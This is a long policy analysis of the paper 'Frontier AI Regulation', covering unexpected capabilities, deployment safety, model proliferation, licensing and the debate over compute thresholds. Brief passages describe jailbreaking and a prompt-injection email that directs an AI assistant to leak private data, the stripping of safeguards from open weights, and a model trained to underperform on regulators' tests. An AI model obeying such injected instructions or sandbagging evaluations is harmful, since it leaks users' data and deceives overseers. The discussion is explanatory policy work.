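Schaeffer and colleagues weakened the evidence for sudden changes without giving developers a general way to forecast abilities. Performance can improve smoothly with model size and still surprise a developer who has measured it at only a few sizes. PaLM, for example, came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times the size of the one before. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

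The dispute is only about forecasting, so it does not affect the claim that developers can miss abilities in a finished model. Even if every ability improved smoothly with scale, nobody could plot the curve for a task nobody had thought to test, and users would still find better prompts and connect the model to new tools.

### Keeping a released model from causing harm

Knowing everything a model can do would not make it safe to release. Anderljung and colleagues called the remaining difficulty the deployment safety problem.

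Part of the problem is technical. Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want a deep-learning model to do, and to make sure the model does it. A model can therefore cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intended.

Malicious users are another part of the problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient might contain hidden instructions for an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Anderljung and colleagues thought that safeguards were improving but were not sure that developers would ever be able to prevent misuse reliably in new situations.

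The last part would remain even if a model always followed its developer's rules, because whether a use is harmful often depends on facts the developer cannot see. A model that can write a company's internal messages can also help a propagandist spread disinformation. The same change to a photograph of someone can be an artist's work if that person agreed to it, or harassment if they did not. Nearly any restriction that stops the harmful uses will also block some good ones.

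Most of the examples in this part of the paper involve modest harms. A safeguard's flaws matter more when the harm it is meant to prevent is worse. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts to write spam is useful, but it would be poor protection against people seeking instructions that could kill thousands, since an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

### How models spread

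The proliferation problem starts with advanced models being vastly cheaper to use than to create. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, so many more people could afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one. Running the largest models usually took specialised hardware, but people could rent it through the cloud.

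A model can spread when its developer releases it openly, or when someone else reproduces or steals it. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, and gave five examples with the time each took.

| Original model | What followed | How it spread | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia) | Public use of the same model | Open release | Immediate |
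| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold | Reproduction by outside researchers | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | Comparable model built by another company | About 7 months |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Public copies of the same model | Unauthorised posting online | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | Training on another model's answers | About 3 months |

StyleGAN generates realistic pictures of human faces. Nvidia released it openly in February 2019, and later that year investigators discovered fake social media accounts that used its pictures. StyleGAN is the only one of the five examples for which the paper describes a harmful use. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins, and the researchers who reproduced it made their version freely available. Both are specialised models, so neither would count as frontier AI under the paper's definition.

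The seven months between the language models GPT-3 and Gopher make this example seem more alarming than it is. The interval runs from May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, to December 2020, when DeepMind developed Gopher, which it did not announce for another year. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher set new records on most of the 152 tasks on which DeepMind tested it. One wealthy company had matched another, which does not show that a criminal group could have done the same.

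LLaMA is the clearest example of a developer losing control of its model. Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in violation of Meta's terms. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without Meta's permission.

Alpaca needs the most qualification. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) built the model at Stanford for under $600. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

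Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 rather than ChatGPT, and acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than the model it imitated. They later took the public demonstration offline, citing the cost and inadequate content filters. The $600 figure excludes what Meta had spent on LLaMA, which the method required.

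Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that, according to later research, models trained this way do not match the larger model's capabilities. They cited *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained a series of models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But broad imitation did not improve the original models' performance on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes made it worse. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and many of the raters had not noticed.

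The same study had a less reassuring result when Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic examples of a single task, answering factual questions based on Wikipedia. The model improved greatly at the task and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Low-cost imitation did not reproduce ChatGPT's abilities as a whole, but it could transfer a narrow skill. This matters for public safety because someone planning a particular kind of attack may need only one skill.

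The examples suggest that models spread almost at once when their weights get out, but that rebuilding one from scratch can take as much money and skill as building the original. Anderljung and colleagues said that the cases were not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. They considered open release an important public good in general, because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold their makers to account. They suggested delaying the open release of potentially dangerous models until developers could show that deployment was safe, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it.

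### Why the problems are worse together

Anderljung and colleagues argued that the three problems reinforce one another. Developers normally design safeguards against harms they know about, but if a model may have undiscovered abilities, the safeguards also have to work against harms nobody has identified. Training a model to refuse questions about known poisons, for example, might do nothing about an unexpected ability to break into computer systems.

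Once a model proliferates, its developer can then no longer correct a mistake. Suppose a company runs a model on its own servers and learns six months after release that a new prompting technique makes the model good at designing weapons. The company can block the relevant requests, retrain the model or withdraw it. If it had published the weights instead, people could keep using their copies and remove any built-in safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a developer may not know how important it was to contain a model until someone has copied, reproduced or stolen it. Someone could also steal a model before its release, including one the company had decided to keep private.

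Progress on any one of the problems would therefore make the others less serious. A developer that knew all of a model's abilities could keep the public from using the dangerous ones. Perfect safeguards would make hidden abilities matter less, at least while the developer kept control of the model. If models could not spread, a company that discovered a dangerous ability late could fix the problem by changing its own service. The argument for special rules is strongest for a model that is hard to test, hard to control and easy to copy, and much weaker for one that stays on its developer's servers.

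### Why rules for particular uses are not enough

Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, were valuable but insufficient. A regulator can identify the hospitals and power companies in its country and punish those that break the rules. It has much less power over criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, who may be the ones to exploit an ability that no regulator foresaw.

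This argument depends heavily on surprise. Anderljung and colleagues left specialised models out of their definition of frontier AI, although such models can be extremely dangerous. In one experiment, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Someone who builds a model to find poisons intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so a legislature can pass a law aimed at that activity and courts can more easily hold the developer responsible. The developer of a general-purpose model may create the same danger without meaning to or knowing it.

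Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover a model's whole life. It has to start during development, because someone could steal the model before release, and apply again before general release, while the developer can still change or withhold it. It also has to continue after release, because users may discover or add new abilities. This reasoning explains why developers should have duties before anyone has chosen a use for the model. It doesn't settle whether they should also need a government licence, since a law could require testing, security and monitoring without one.

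## What registration, supervision and licences were each meant to solve

Anderljung and colleagues described three problems in one part of their paper and regulatory tools in another, and only sometimes said which problem a tool was meant to solve. They wanted governments to support the writing of safety standards and to learn more about what developers were doing. To make developers follow the standards, they considered voluntary certification, supervision backed by penalties, and separate licences to release and to develop a model. Stanford HAI uses the term "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that does not fix the risk it was meant to address. Checking these tools for a mismatch requires inferring which problem some of them were meant to solve.

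### Information for regulators

*Frontier AI Regulation* calls for "registration and reporting requirements" in its abstract, but the body of the paper does not specify who would have to register, what they would have to file, or when. It describes four other ways for a regulator to learn about frontier AI. Companies could volunteer documents about their models and how they built them. The law could require these disclosures. Regulators could audit companies against established risk-management frameworks, or have outsiders do it. Whistleblower laws could protect employees who report safety problems to the authorities. Government registration comes up only in comparisons with other fields, such as the US database of people who work with dangerous pathogens.

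Anderljung came a little closer to describing a register in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, just after the paper came out. He suggested that part of the government could invite developers to say in advance which systems they planned to build and release. In a January 2024 article, Anderljung and Korinek, an economist and co-author of the paper, added "model registration" to the list of ways to inform regulators, again without explaining how it would work.

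All these measures can apply at any time from planning a model to long after its release, and none of them stops a company from doing anything. Anderljung and colleagues justified them by arguing that regulators who do not understand an industry may aim at the wrong targets or write rules that fail or backfire. That argument applies to any industry, and the paper did not tie it to any of the three problems.

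One can easily infer a link between reporting requirements and unexpected capabilities, but it is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A regulator could learn from advance notice who is training a large model, where, and with how much computation, but not what the model will be able to do. Unexpected capabilities are a better reason to make companies report what they later learn from tests and users, because otherwise the company may be the only one to know.

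This part of the paper warns about proliferation because a regulator's files on frontier models would be valuable to a thief. The paper recommends that regulators collect only the information they clearly need, limit how long they keep it, and let few people see it.

Information is also of limited use to a government that cannot act on it. Anderljung and Korinek imagined the US Department of Commerce learning that a company planned to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and they were not sure the government could do anything about it. The president has emergency powers, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair business practices, but Congress did not design either power for this purpose.

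### Voluntary certification

In a certification scheme, companies choose to follow a set of standards and an outside body checks that they do. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could speed this up by bringing companies, experts and the public together to agree on the standards, and by encouraging organisations that could do the checking. The scheme applies only to companies that join, and their main incentive to do so is that customers may prefer a certified product.

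Voluntary standards were meant partly to prepare for stricter rules. A company that adopts them has to hire staff and set up procedures it would also need under compulsory regulation, and governments often turn such standards into law. European Union product-safety law, for example, sets a general requirement and relies on standards for the technical details.

"Frontier AI Regulation" predicts that certification alone will be insufficient for frontier models. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that competition would discourage companies from acting responsibly. A company that spends three months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. This competitive pressure would be a reason for compulsory rules even if developers understood their products perfectly, so it is separate from the three problems. At most, those problems make a failure of self-regulation more harmful, because a careless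 company might release a model with an ability nobody knew about and then be unable to recall the model.

### Supervision with penalties

Under supervision, safety standards become legal duties and a standing authority enforces them. Anderljung and colleagues took many of their examples from finance. Regulators in the United States and the EU publish the names of firms and people they have punished for market abuse, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies. An AI authority could likewise name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. The paper gives the example of a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring the required standards and the regulator's explicit instructions. To detect violations, the authority might need the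 power to demand documents, inspect premises and order audits. Companies might also have to report serious accidents without being asked.

If the law requires a company to test its model before release, skipping the tests is an offence even if the model is harmless, so a supervisor can act before any harm occurs.

*Frontier AI Regulation* justifies supervision as a deterrent but does not say which of the three problems it was meant to solve. On unexpected capabilities, it says that rules may fail to prevent severe risks unless they require sufficient testing before release. A supervisor could enforce that requirement without predicting what the tests would find. The paper therefore explicitly links unexpected capabilities to a duty to test, but the link from that duty to supervision is an inference, and the duty itself does not require a licence.

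The deployment safety problem is another reason for a standing authority, though this is also an inference. Attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, so a check made at release soon goes out of date. A supervisor can require fixes for as long as the model is in use.

Supervision handles proliferation worst. A large fine may persuade companies to guard their models more carefully, but it does not recover a stolen model. Criminals or a foreign government may have the copy, and the authority cannot effectively punish them.

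### Permission to release

Under a deployment licence, the government rather than the company would decide whether a new frontier model could be widely released. The developer would have to show that it met specified safety standards, and keep meeting them to keep the licence. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to drug approval. Anderljung described a similar procedure to 80,000 Hours, using the example of a new aircraft. The manufacturer submits its documents, and the regulator can send independent people to check them or consult a committee before it decides. He expected the requirement to cover only a handful of systems, since companies were releasing fewer than a dozen frontier models a year.

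The passage on licensing describes it as a way to prevent violations, whereas supervision punishes them afterwards. It does not mention any of the three problems by name. An appendix explains why prevention might be necessary. The regulation was meant to cover only the development of models that could do such serious harm that "ex post remedies will be insufficient". This argument rests on the severity of the harm, so it would also apply to a nuclear power station that engineers understood completely.

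In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung argued that the three problems together call for regulation to start before somebody uses a model for a particular purpose. He worried that a company would discover a dangerous ability only after copies of the model had spread, when "you can't walk it back". His argument depends on both unexpected capabilities and proliferation.

This is a strong argument for checking a model before release, but a law could require the check and still let the company decide whether to release the model. A licence matters when the company and the regulator might judge the results differently, because the company can't release the model until the regulator is satisfied. Without a licence requirement, a company that considers its results good enough can release the model, and the regulator must either find grounds to intervene in time or object afterwards.

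For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggested that companies might have to make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. They thought the regulator should not have to prove that a model was unsafe, because the risks were high and companies had far more technical expertise. Unexpected capabilities strengthen this argument, because a regulator could not prove a model unsafe on the basis of a dangerous ability that nobody had found yet.

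But a licence gives the regulator no information beyond what the tests provide. If a company has looked for a dangerous ability and found nothing, the regulator has the same inconclusive result. It can ask for more tests, restrict the release or refuse permission, but refusing every model that might have unexpected dangerous abilities would mean refusing nearly all of them. The paper suggested a milder approach for uncertain cases, in which a developer could release the model, watch it carefully for a period such as 12 months, and restrict the transfer of its weights to high-risk parties.

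Anderljung also had a reason for licensing that depends mainly on proliferation. He told 80,000 Hours that models perhaps one or two generations behind the frontier would probably always be more widely available than the newest ones. Licences would keep the newest models under tighter control for a while, giving society time to prepare before similar models became common. In a footnote on support for licensing, Anderljung and colleagues quoted Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, who wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing the most capable tools around the world, including with America's competitors.

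### Permission to train

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development licence might be added if a deployment licence alone proved inadequate. Before training a frontier model, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a record of risks and safety incidents, and assessed the risks of each new training run in advance. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to help smaller companies with the cost.

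They gave three reasons for regulating models before release. The first was that someone can steal or leak a model before then, so a rule that applies only from release may come too late. They explicitly linked this risk to proliferation. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, made the same argument in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), using the example of a competing country that steals a new model during training from a poorly protected computing cluster. He suggested that the government could license the computing facility, the training and the release separately. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval scheme, also recommends regulating from early development onwards "to protect against theft and noncompliance."

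Another reason was that companies use models before releasing them. Their staff work with the models, and they give early versions to small groups of outside testers. A company might never sell a model, and instead sell what the model invents. This reason does not fit neatly under any of the three problems, but it is closest to deployment safety, since a model used inside a company can cause harm if its safeguards are weak.

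Internal use has become much more important since 2023. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often give their own researchers versions of a model that comply with any request. Companies can also let internal systems change code and start training runs. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and outside researchers report on what the model does, but nobody outside sees how the company uses a model internally. The paper cites a US bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which regulators could enforce the rules only once a company released a system externally. A development licence would close this gap, but so would a law that counted internal use as deployment.

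The remaining reason given for a licence was that a regulator overseeing development learns about new models sooner and can update its rules faster. The paper called this an "added benefit". It is weak support for a licence because a reporting duty could supply much of the same information.

Unexpected capabilities played a small part in this argument, and they also make a development licence harder to operate, because a regulator approving a training run must judge a model that does not exist yet. It can more easily judge the company's security and procedures, which may be why Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that licensing the developer seemed more useful than licensing each training run. His preferred regime would license developers and releases, and "probably" training runs too.

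The risk of unexpected capabilities does support one kind of limit on training, a cap on how much more computation a model can use than its predecessor. Anderljung mentioned a rule against increases of 100 or 1,000 times, because nobody knows what would happen after such a large step. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, before getting permission to train a model, a company would have to estimate how the model's capabilities will develop. *Certified Safe* also suggests repeating the estimates at intervals during training to see how predictable the training is. If the estimates were badly wrong, a regulator could act before the model was finished.

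The paper compared development licences to US rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous biological agents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for testing, and holders of the biological agents must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The biological comparison is more relevant to theft than to unexpected capabilities, because the government already knows that the agents on its list are dangerous.

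A deployment licence could partly serve the same purpose. Smith pointed out that the government could make the licence depend on how safely and securely the company had trained the model. A company that hoped to sell its model would then have a reason to protect it from the start. But this would not affect a company that never planned a release, and refusing a licence would come too late if somebody had already stolen the model.

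### Removing one problem at a time

If developers could tell before training exactly what a model would be able to do, including with tools and prompts that other people might add later, the strictest rules could apply to far fewer models. Regulators could require licences only for models that would have abilities they considered too dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues already preferred targeted laws for specialised models whose dangers the developer intends or can foresee. It would still be reasonable to require a licence for a general-purpose model known to be able to design new pathogens, because its safeguards might fail and copies might spread. Regulators would also still need information, since a company might lie about what it knew its model could do.

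"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier AI as models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of its proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a given model had them. The possibility of unexpected capabilities is therefore mainly a reason for the rules to cover models that may turn out to be safe. How strict the rules are depends more on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it.

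If safeguards were reliable, a company could let the public use a model on its servers without much risk, even if the model had undiscovered abilities. The regulator would mainly have to confirm that the safeguards worked. But someone who has the model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study that found this could be done to one of Meta's openly released models for less than $200. A deployment licence would therefore still make sense for open releases, and a development licence would still help to prevent theft. Both would lose most of their purpose only if nobody could remove the safeguards.

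If nobody could copy, steal or reproduce a model, a supervisor could prevent much of the harm that a deployment licence is meant to prevent. When a dangerous ability came to light, the supervisor could order the company to withdraw the model, and nobody could use that ability any longer. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies to be able to withdraw models quickly, and advised against using them where sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. But withdrawal does not undo harm already done, so checking a model before release would still be worthwhile if a single user could start a pandemic with it in the first week. A development licence would lose its main justification, the risk of theft, and would have to be justified by the risks of internal use and the regulator's need for visibility.

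The table shows the problem each tool was meant to solve. The reasons for a development licence come directly from the paper, but most of the other links between tools and problems are inferences from its arguments.

| Tool | If capabilities were predictable | If safeguards were reliable | If models did not spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for regulators | Still needed to check what companies declare | Still needed to check the safeguards | Still needed |
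| Voluntary certification | Easier, because assessors would know what to look for | Still useful for checking safeguards and security | Still useful for checking tests and safeguards |
| Supervision with penalties | Still needed, mainly for models known to be dangerous | Still needed, mainly for security and open release | More effective, because withdrawal would work |
| Deployment licence | Needed only for models known to be dangerous | Needed mainly for open release | Needed only if severe harm could come before withdrawal |
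| Development licence | Needed only for models expected to be dangerous | Still needed to prevent theft | Weak, resting on internal use and visibility |

The two licences address different problems, though no tool becomes useless when a single problem disappears. A licence to release every frontier model makes most sense if capabilities are unpredictable and mistakes are hard to reverse, while a licence to train makes most sense if thieves are likely to target the model. Someone who thinks developers can forecast capabilities quite well could therefore still support strict security rules during training. Even if capabilities are very unpredictable, one could prefer compulsory testing under a supervisor to a release licence, particularly for models that stay on the developer's servers.

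### When the authors thought licences would be justified

Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, when there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They did not call for licences straight away, and thought licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now".

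The demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with the unexpected capabilities problem, because a licence is supposed to protect the public from dangers that nobody has detected, yet the government is supposed to have evidence of danger before it requires one. It can do both if evidence about a whole class of models is enough. Regulators might learn, for example, that several recent models had come close to being able to help with a biological attack, and then require a licence for anything more capable. If they waited for proof that a particular model was dangerous, the proof might arrive after its release. "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" acknowledged this difficulty in general terms, and called for regulators to be ready before the biggest risks appeared but also to know enough about those risks to write sensible rules.

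They also differed in how much they wanted licences. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he was fairly confident in the proposed regime and that other authors were less certain. In a post about the paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, co-author Jess Whittlestone's institute, the writer's personal view was that some form of licensing for frontier development would probably be necessary. The writer also warned that licence requirements could become a "tick box" exercise.

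The paper warned against acting too early because of the same uncertainty that motivated the rules. Anderljung and colleagues feared that premature regulation would fix poor standards in place while researchers were still learning what the models could do, and that badly designed rules could even slow research on making AI safer. They recommended investing first in standards and tests, and updating the requirements regularly.

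A regulator would also need enough expertise to question what companies told it. Without that, the industry could come to control its regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. The paper suggested involving many interest groups in writing the rules, relying on independent experts, rotating staff between roles, and making officials wait before taking jobs at companies they had regulated.

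Even a competent and independent regulator could make the largest companies more powerful, because licences might leave only a few firms able to build the most capable models. The authors wanted the government to be able to stop these firms from abusing their position, and to support wide access to low-risk systems. They also worried that a corrupt or authoritarian government, or a narrow political faction, could abuse the power to decide who may develop or release advanced AI. They asked what checks and balances would prevent this but did not offer an answer.

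Licensing also depends on regulators finding the companies that need a licence. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computation, so the rules would apply to only a handful of companies. Anderljung suggested to 80,000 Hours that cloud providers could check whether their largest customers had a licence or were doing work that did not require one. Developers could also train licensed models to give a distinctive answer to a particular question, so that inspectors could recognise them later. These checks would fail if millions of people could afford to train a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments might then have to focus on how people use models and on defences against misuse.

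Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. The proposed solution was to regulate which models people in a country can use, since a company that wants those customers has to comply wherever it is based. This works well for a deployment licence but does much less for a development licence, because a company can train a model in another country, and a thief can steal it there, before the company applies to sell it.

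## Which models would be covered, and what they would have to pass

A law that gives developers duties before they train a dangerous model has to define which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues could not define these models by their dangerous abilities, because they thought nobody could reliably tell before training whether a model would have them. A duty that began only when a test revealed such an ability would come too late to make the training safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that rules triggered by dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

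### Covering models that could be dangerous

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) avoided the problem of unexpected capabilities by covering models that *could* be dangerous. Somebody still has to decide which models those are, and the paper described its own definition as too imprecise for a law. According to an appendix, a developer should be able to work out before training whether the rules would apply. No test results exist at that stage, so a legal definition might refer to the data, algorithms and computation the developer plans to use.

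A law would also have to define how dangerous a capability must be to count. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list of capabilities, but Anderljung and colleagues worried that the list would keep growing. A legislature could limit this by requiring the regulator to consider how much harm a capability would add beyond what people could already do. Anderljung and colleagues expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

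The simplest way to decide which models "could" be dangerous was to set a threshold for training computation. The rules might apply to any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP, which was about 300 times the figure for GPT-3 and possibly more than any developer had used by mid-2023. The computation alone would have cost about $100 million or more. Training computation is an objective measure that developers know roughly in advance, and a company that can pay for that much can probably pay to comply with the rules. The paper also suggested exempting all models below the threshold, so that universities and small companies would know they were not covered.

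Another option was to cover any model likely to be more capable than the best models already shown to be safe. The rules would then apply to fewer models as regulators learned more. But a better algorithm or better data can produce a more capable model with less computation. The regulator would have to judge which differences in algorithms and data mattered, using information that companies want to keep secret. It would also have to decide when a model had been shown to be safe, which is difficult because a test that finds no dangerous capabilities is only weak evidence of safety.

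The alternative definition that some of the authors preferred, based on new and broad capabilities, might in practice cover any model trained with more computation than the models already in use. Nobody would have to estimate how likely a model was to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules applied. The drawback is that the threshold would rise as the leading developers advanced. If they moved far ahead, a company could build a model as capable as the previous year's best without being covered, even if that earlier model had turned out to be dangerous.

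Anderljung and colleagues did not settle on any of these options. They accepted that any definition would cover some harmless models.

### How a fixed threshold can fail

An example with invented numbers shows two weaknesses the paper identified in a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and that this much computation costs $100 million. Company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the threshold, and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and trains the model further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $20 million. The model has now had 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, which is over the threshold, although neither company did that much itself.

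If the law counts only the computation each company does itself, it covers neither company. If it counts all the computation that went into the model, it covers Company B, but the regulator has to find Company B among everyone who downloaded the weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. Company A would then have had duties before it published the weights, as would developers who had spent as little as $1 million to $10 million on computation.

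The other weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose better methods cut the amount needed by two-thirds every year, and computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a rate that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites for machine-learning chips.

| | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
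| Cost of reaching the threshold | $100 million | $37 million |
| Computation needed for the original abilities | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Cost of the original abilities | $100 million | $1.4 million |

In the example, after three years a company could build the kind of model the threshold was meant to cover with less than 4 percent of the original computation, and the rules would not cover that model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to models' scores on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. The threshold would then fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rules would cover anyone who could spend $1.4 million, which might include startups and university laboratories.

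Heim and Koessler call this a possible "regulatory dilemma". They also say there might be reason to raise a threshold over time, either because regulators learn that models just above it are harmless or because society gets better at defending itself, so that a given level of ability does less damage.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

By mid-2024, the United States and the European Union had put compute thresholds into their rules. Hooker, one of the 2023 paper's 24 co-authors, thought this was a mistake. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government had justified the threshold it chose.

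Hooker's main argument starts from unexpected capabilities. To choose a threshold scientifically, a government would need to know roughly how much computation it takes for a particular danger to appear. Researchers can predict some skills, such as writing code, from scale, but others improve erratically. Policymakers also want forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond existing models, where they are least reliable. Without knowing when a dangerous ability will appear, nobody can say that 10²⁶ is a better threshold than 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

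*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same problem. It argues that tests of a model's abilities cannot be the main trigger for regulation because they miss failures that nobody has thought of, while computation can at least be measured. Both arguments can be right, because unexpected capabilities are a good reason to use a rough proxy such as computation but also make it impossible to show that the threshold is set at the right level.

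Hooker also gave evidence that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because training computation depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 22 times as much text takes as much computation as training a 176-billion-parameter one.

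The stronger evidence concerns improvements that add little or nothing to training computation, such as step-by-step reasoning, search tools, or generating many answers and keeping the best. Hooker cited an estimate that such techniques can improve a model as much as increasing its training computation 5 to 20 times. A count of training operations also doesn't reflect safety work, so two models with the same total get the same treatment even if only one refuses dangerous requests.

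Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked by an index of several measures, including computation. This threshold would never go out of date, because it would always cover some current models. But a developer could not be sure before training where its model would rank, because the ranking would depend on tests of the finished model and on what competitors released. The proposal therefore suits audits of finished models better than duties during development.

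Heim and Koessler, Anderljung's colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They accepted that computation was a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's loss, a lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. They defended the threshold only as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards each model needed. European law already uses the same kind of filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

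They argued that no other measure worked as well at that stage. Developers can estimate computation before training, and cloud providers can check it without seeing how a model works. A company that cuts computation to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model, but it might train a model to do badly on a regulator's test without making it less capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position and says that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Under a licensing scheme, regulators could therefore use computation to determine which developers must apply for a licence, but not to decide whether to grant it.

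This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since a developer can show that its model is safe and drop the extra precautions. But nobody is obliged to take a closer look at dangerous models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements after training. They expected any weakening of the link between computation and risk to be gradual, and thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

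In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan used it as their main evidence against compute thresholds. It did much better than its rivals in mathematics and programming, and improved further when given more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in these subjects and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can stay under a threshold by training a small model to imitate a larger one, or by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation.

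Even measuring the total computation used to train a model has become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a developer should count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a failed run. Regulators could answer such questions but would have to keep revising the answers as training methods changed, and companies would have an incentive to exploit any gaps.

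### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to large developers, for example any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would cover all its relevant work, including small models like o1-mini. A regulator could ask it to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen algorithm.

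This approach suits the unexpected capabilities problem because the regulator does not have to predict which of a company's models will be dangerous. It suits the proliferation problem much less well. In the earlier example, neither Company B, with its $20 million training run, nor a company that spends $1.4 million three years later would come near $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that their rule would miss dangerous models built by smaller developers and that they did not have "any very good answer" to this. They thought special rules for the leading companies would be needed anyway.

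They were less concerned that a company would split itself up to stay under the limit, because courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and a split would be easy to spot among so few leading developers. They also discussed mixed rules, such as covering every company that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP. This would cover a developer's smaller models too, though the government would still have to define and measure computation.

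### Testing a model and bringing in outsiders

A covered developer would have to meet safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues proposed four they thought suited foundation models in general and several stricter ones for frontier models.

The first standard was a risk assessment covering what dangerous things a model can do and how reliably people can control it. The first part addresses the unexpected-capabilities problem. Developers would test the model during and after training, in part because someone could steal a partially trained copy. The paper called for tests that were cheaper, safer to run and less dependent on the tester's judgement than those available in 2023, and consistent enough to compare models.

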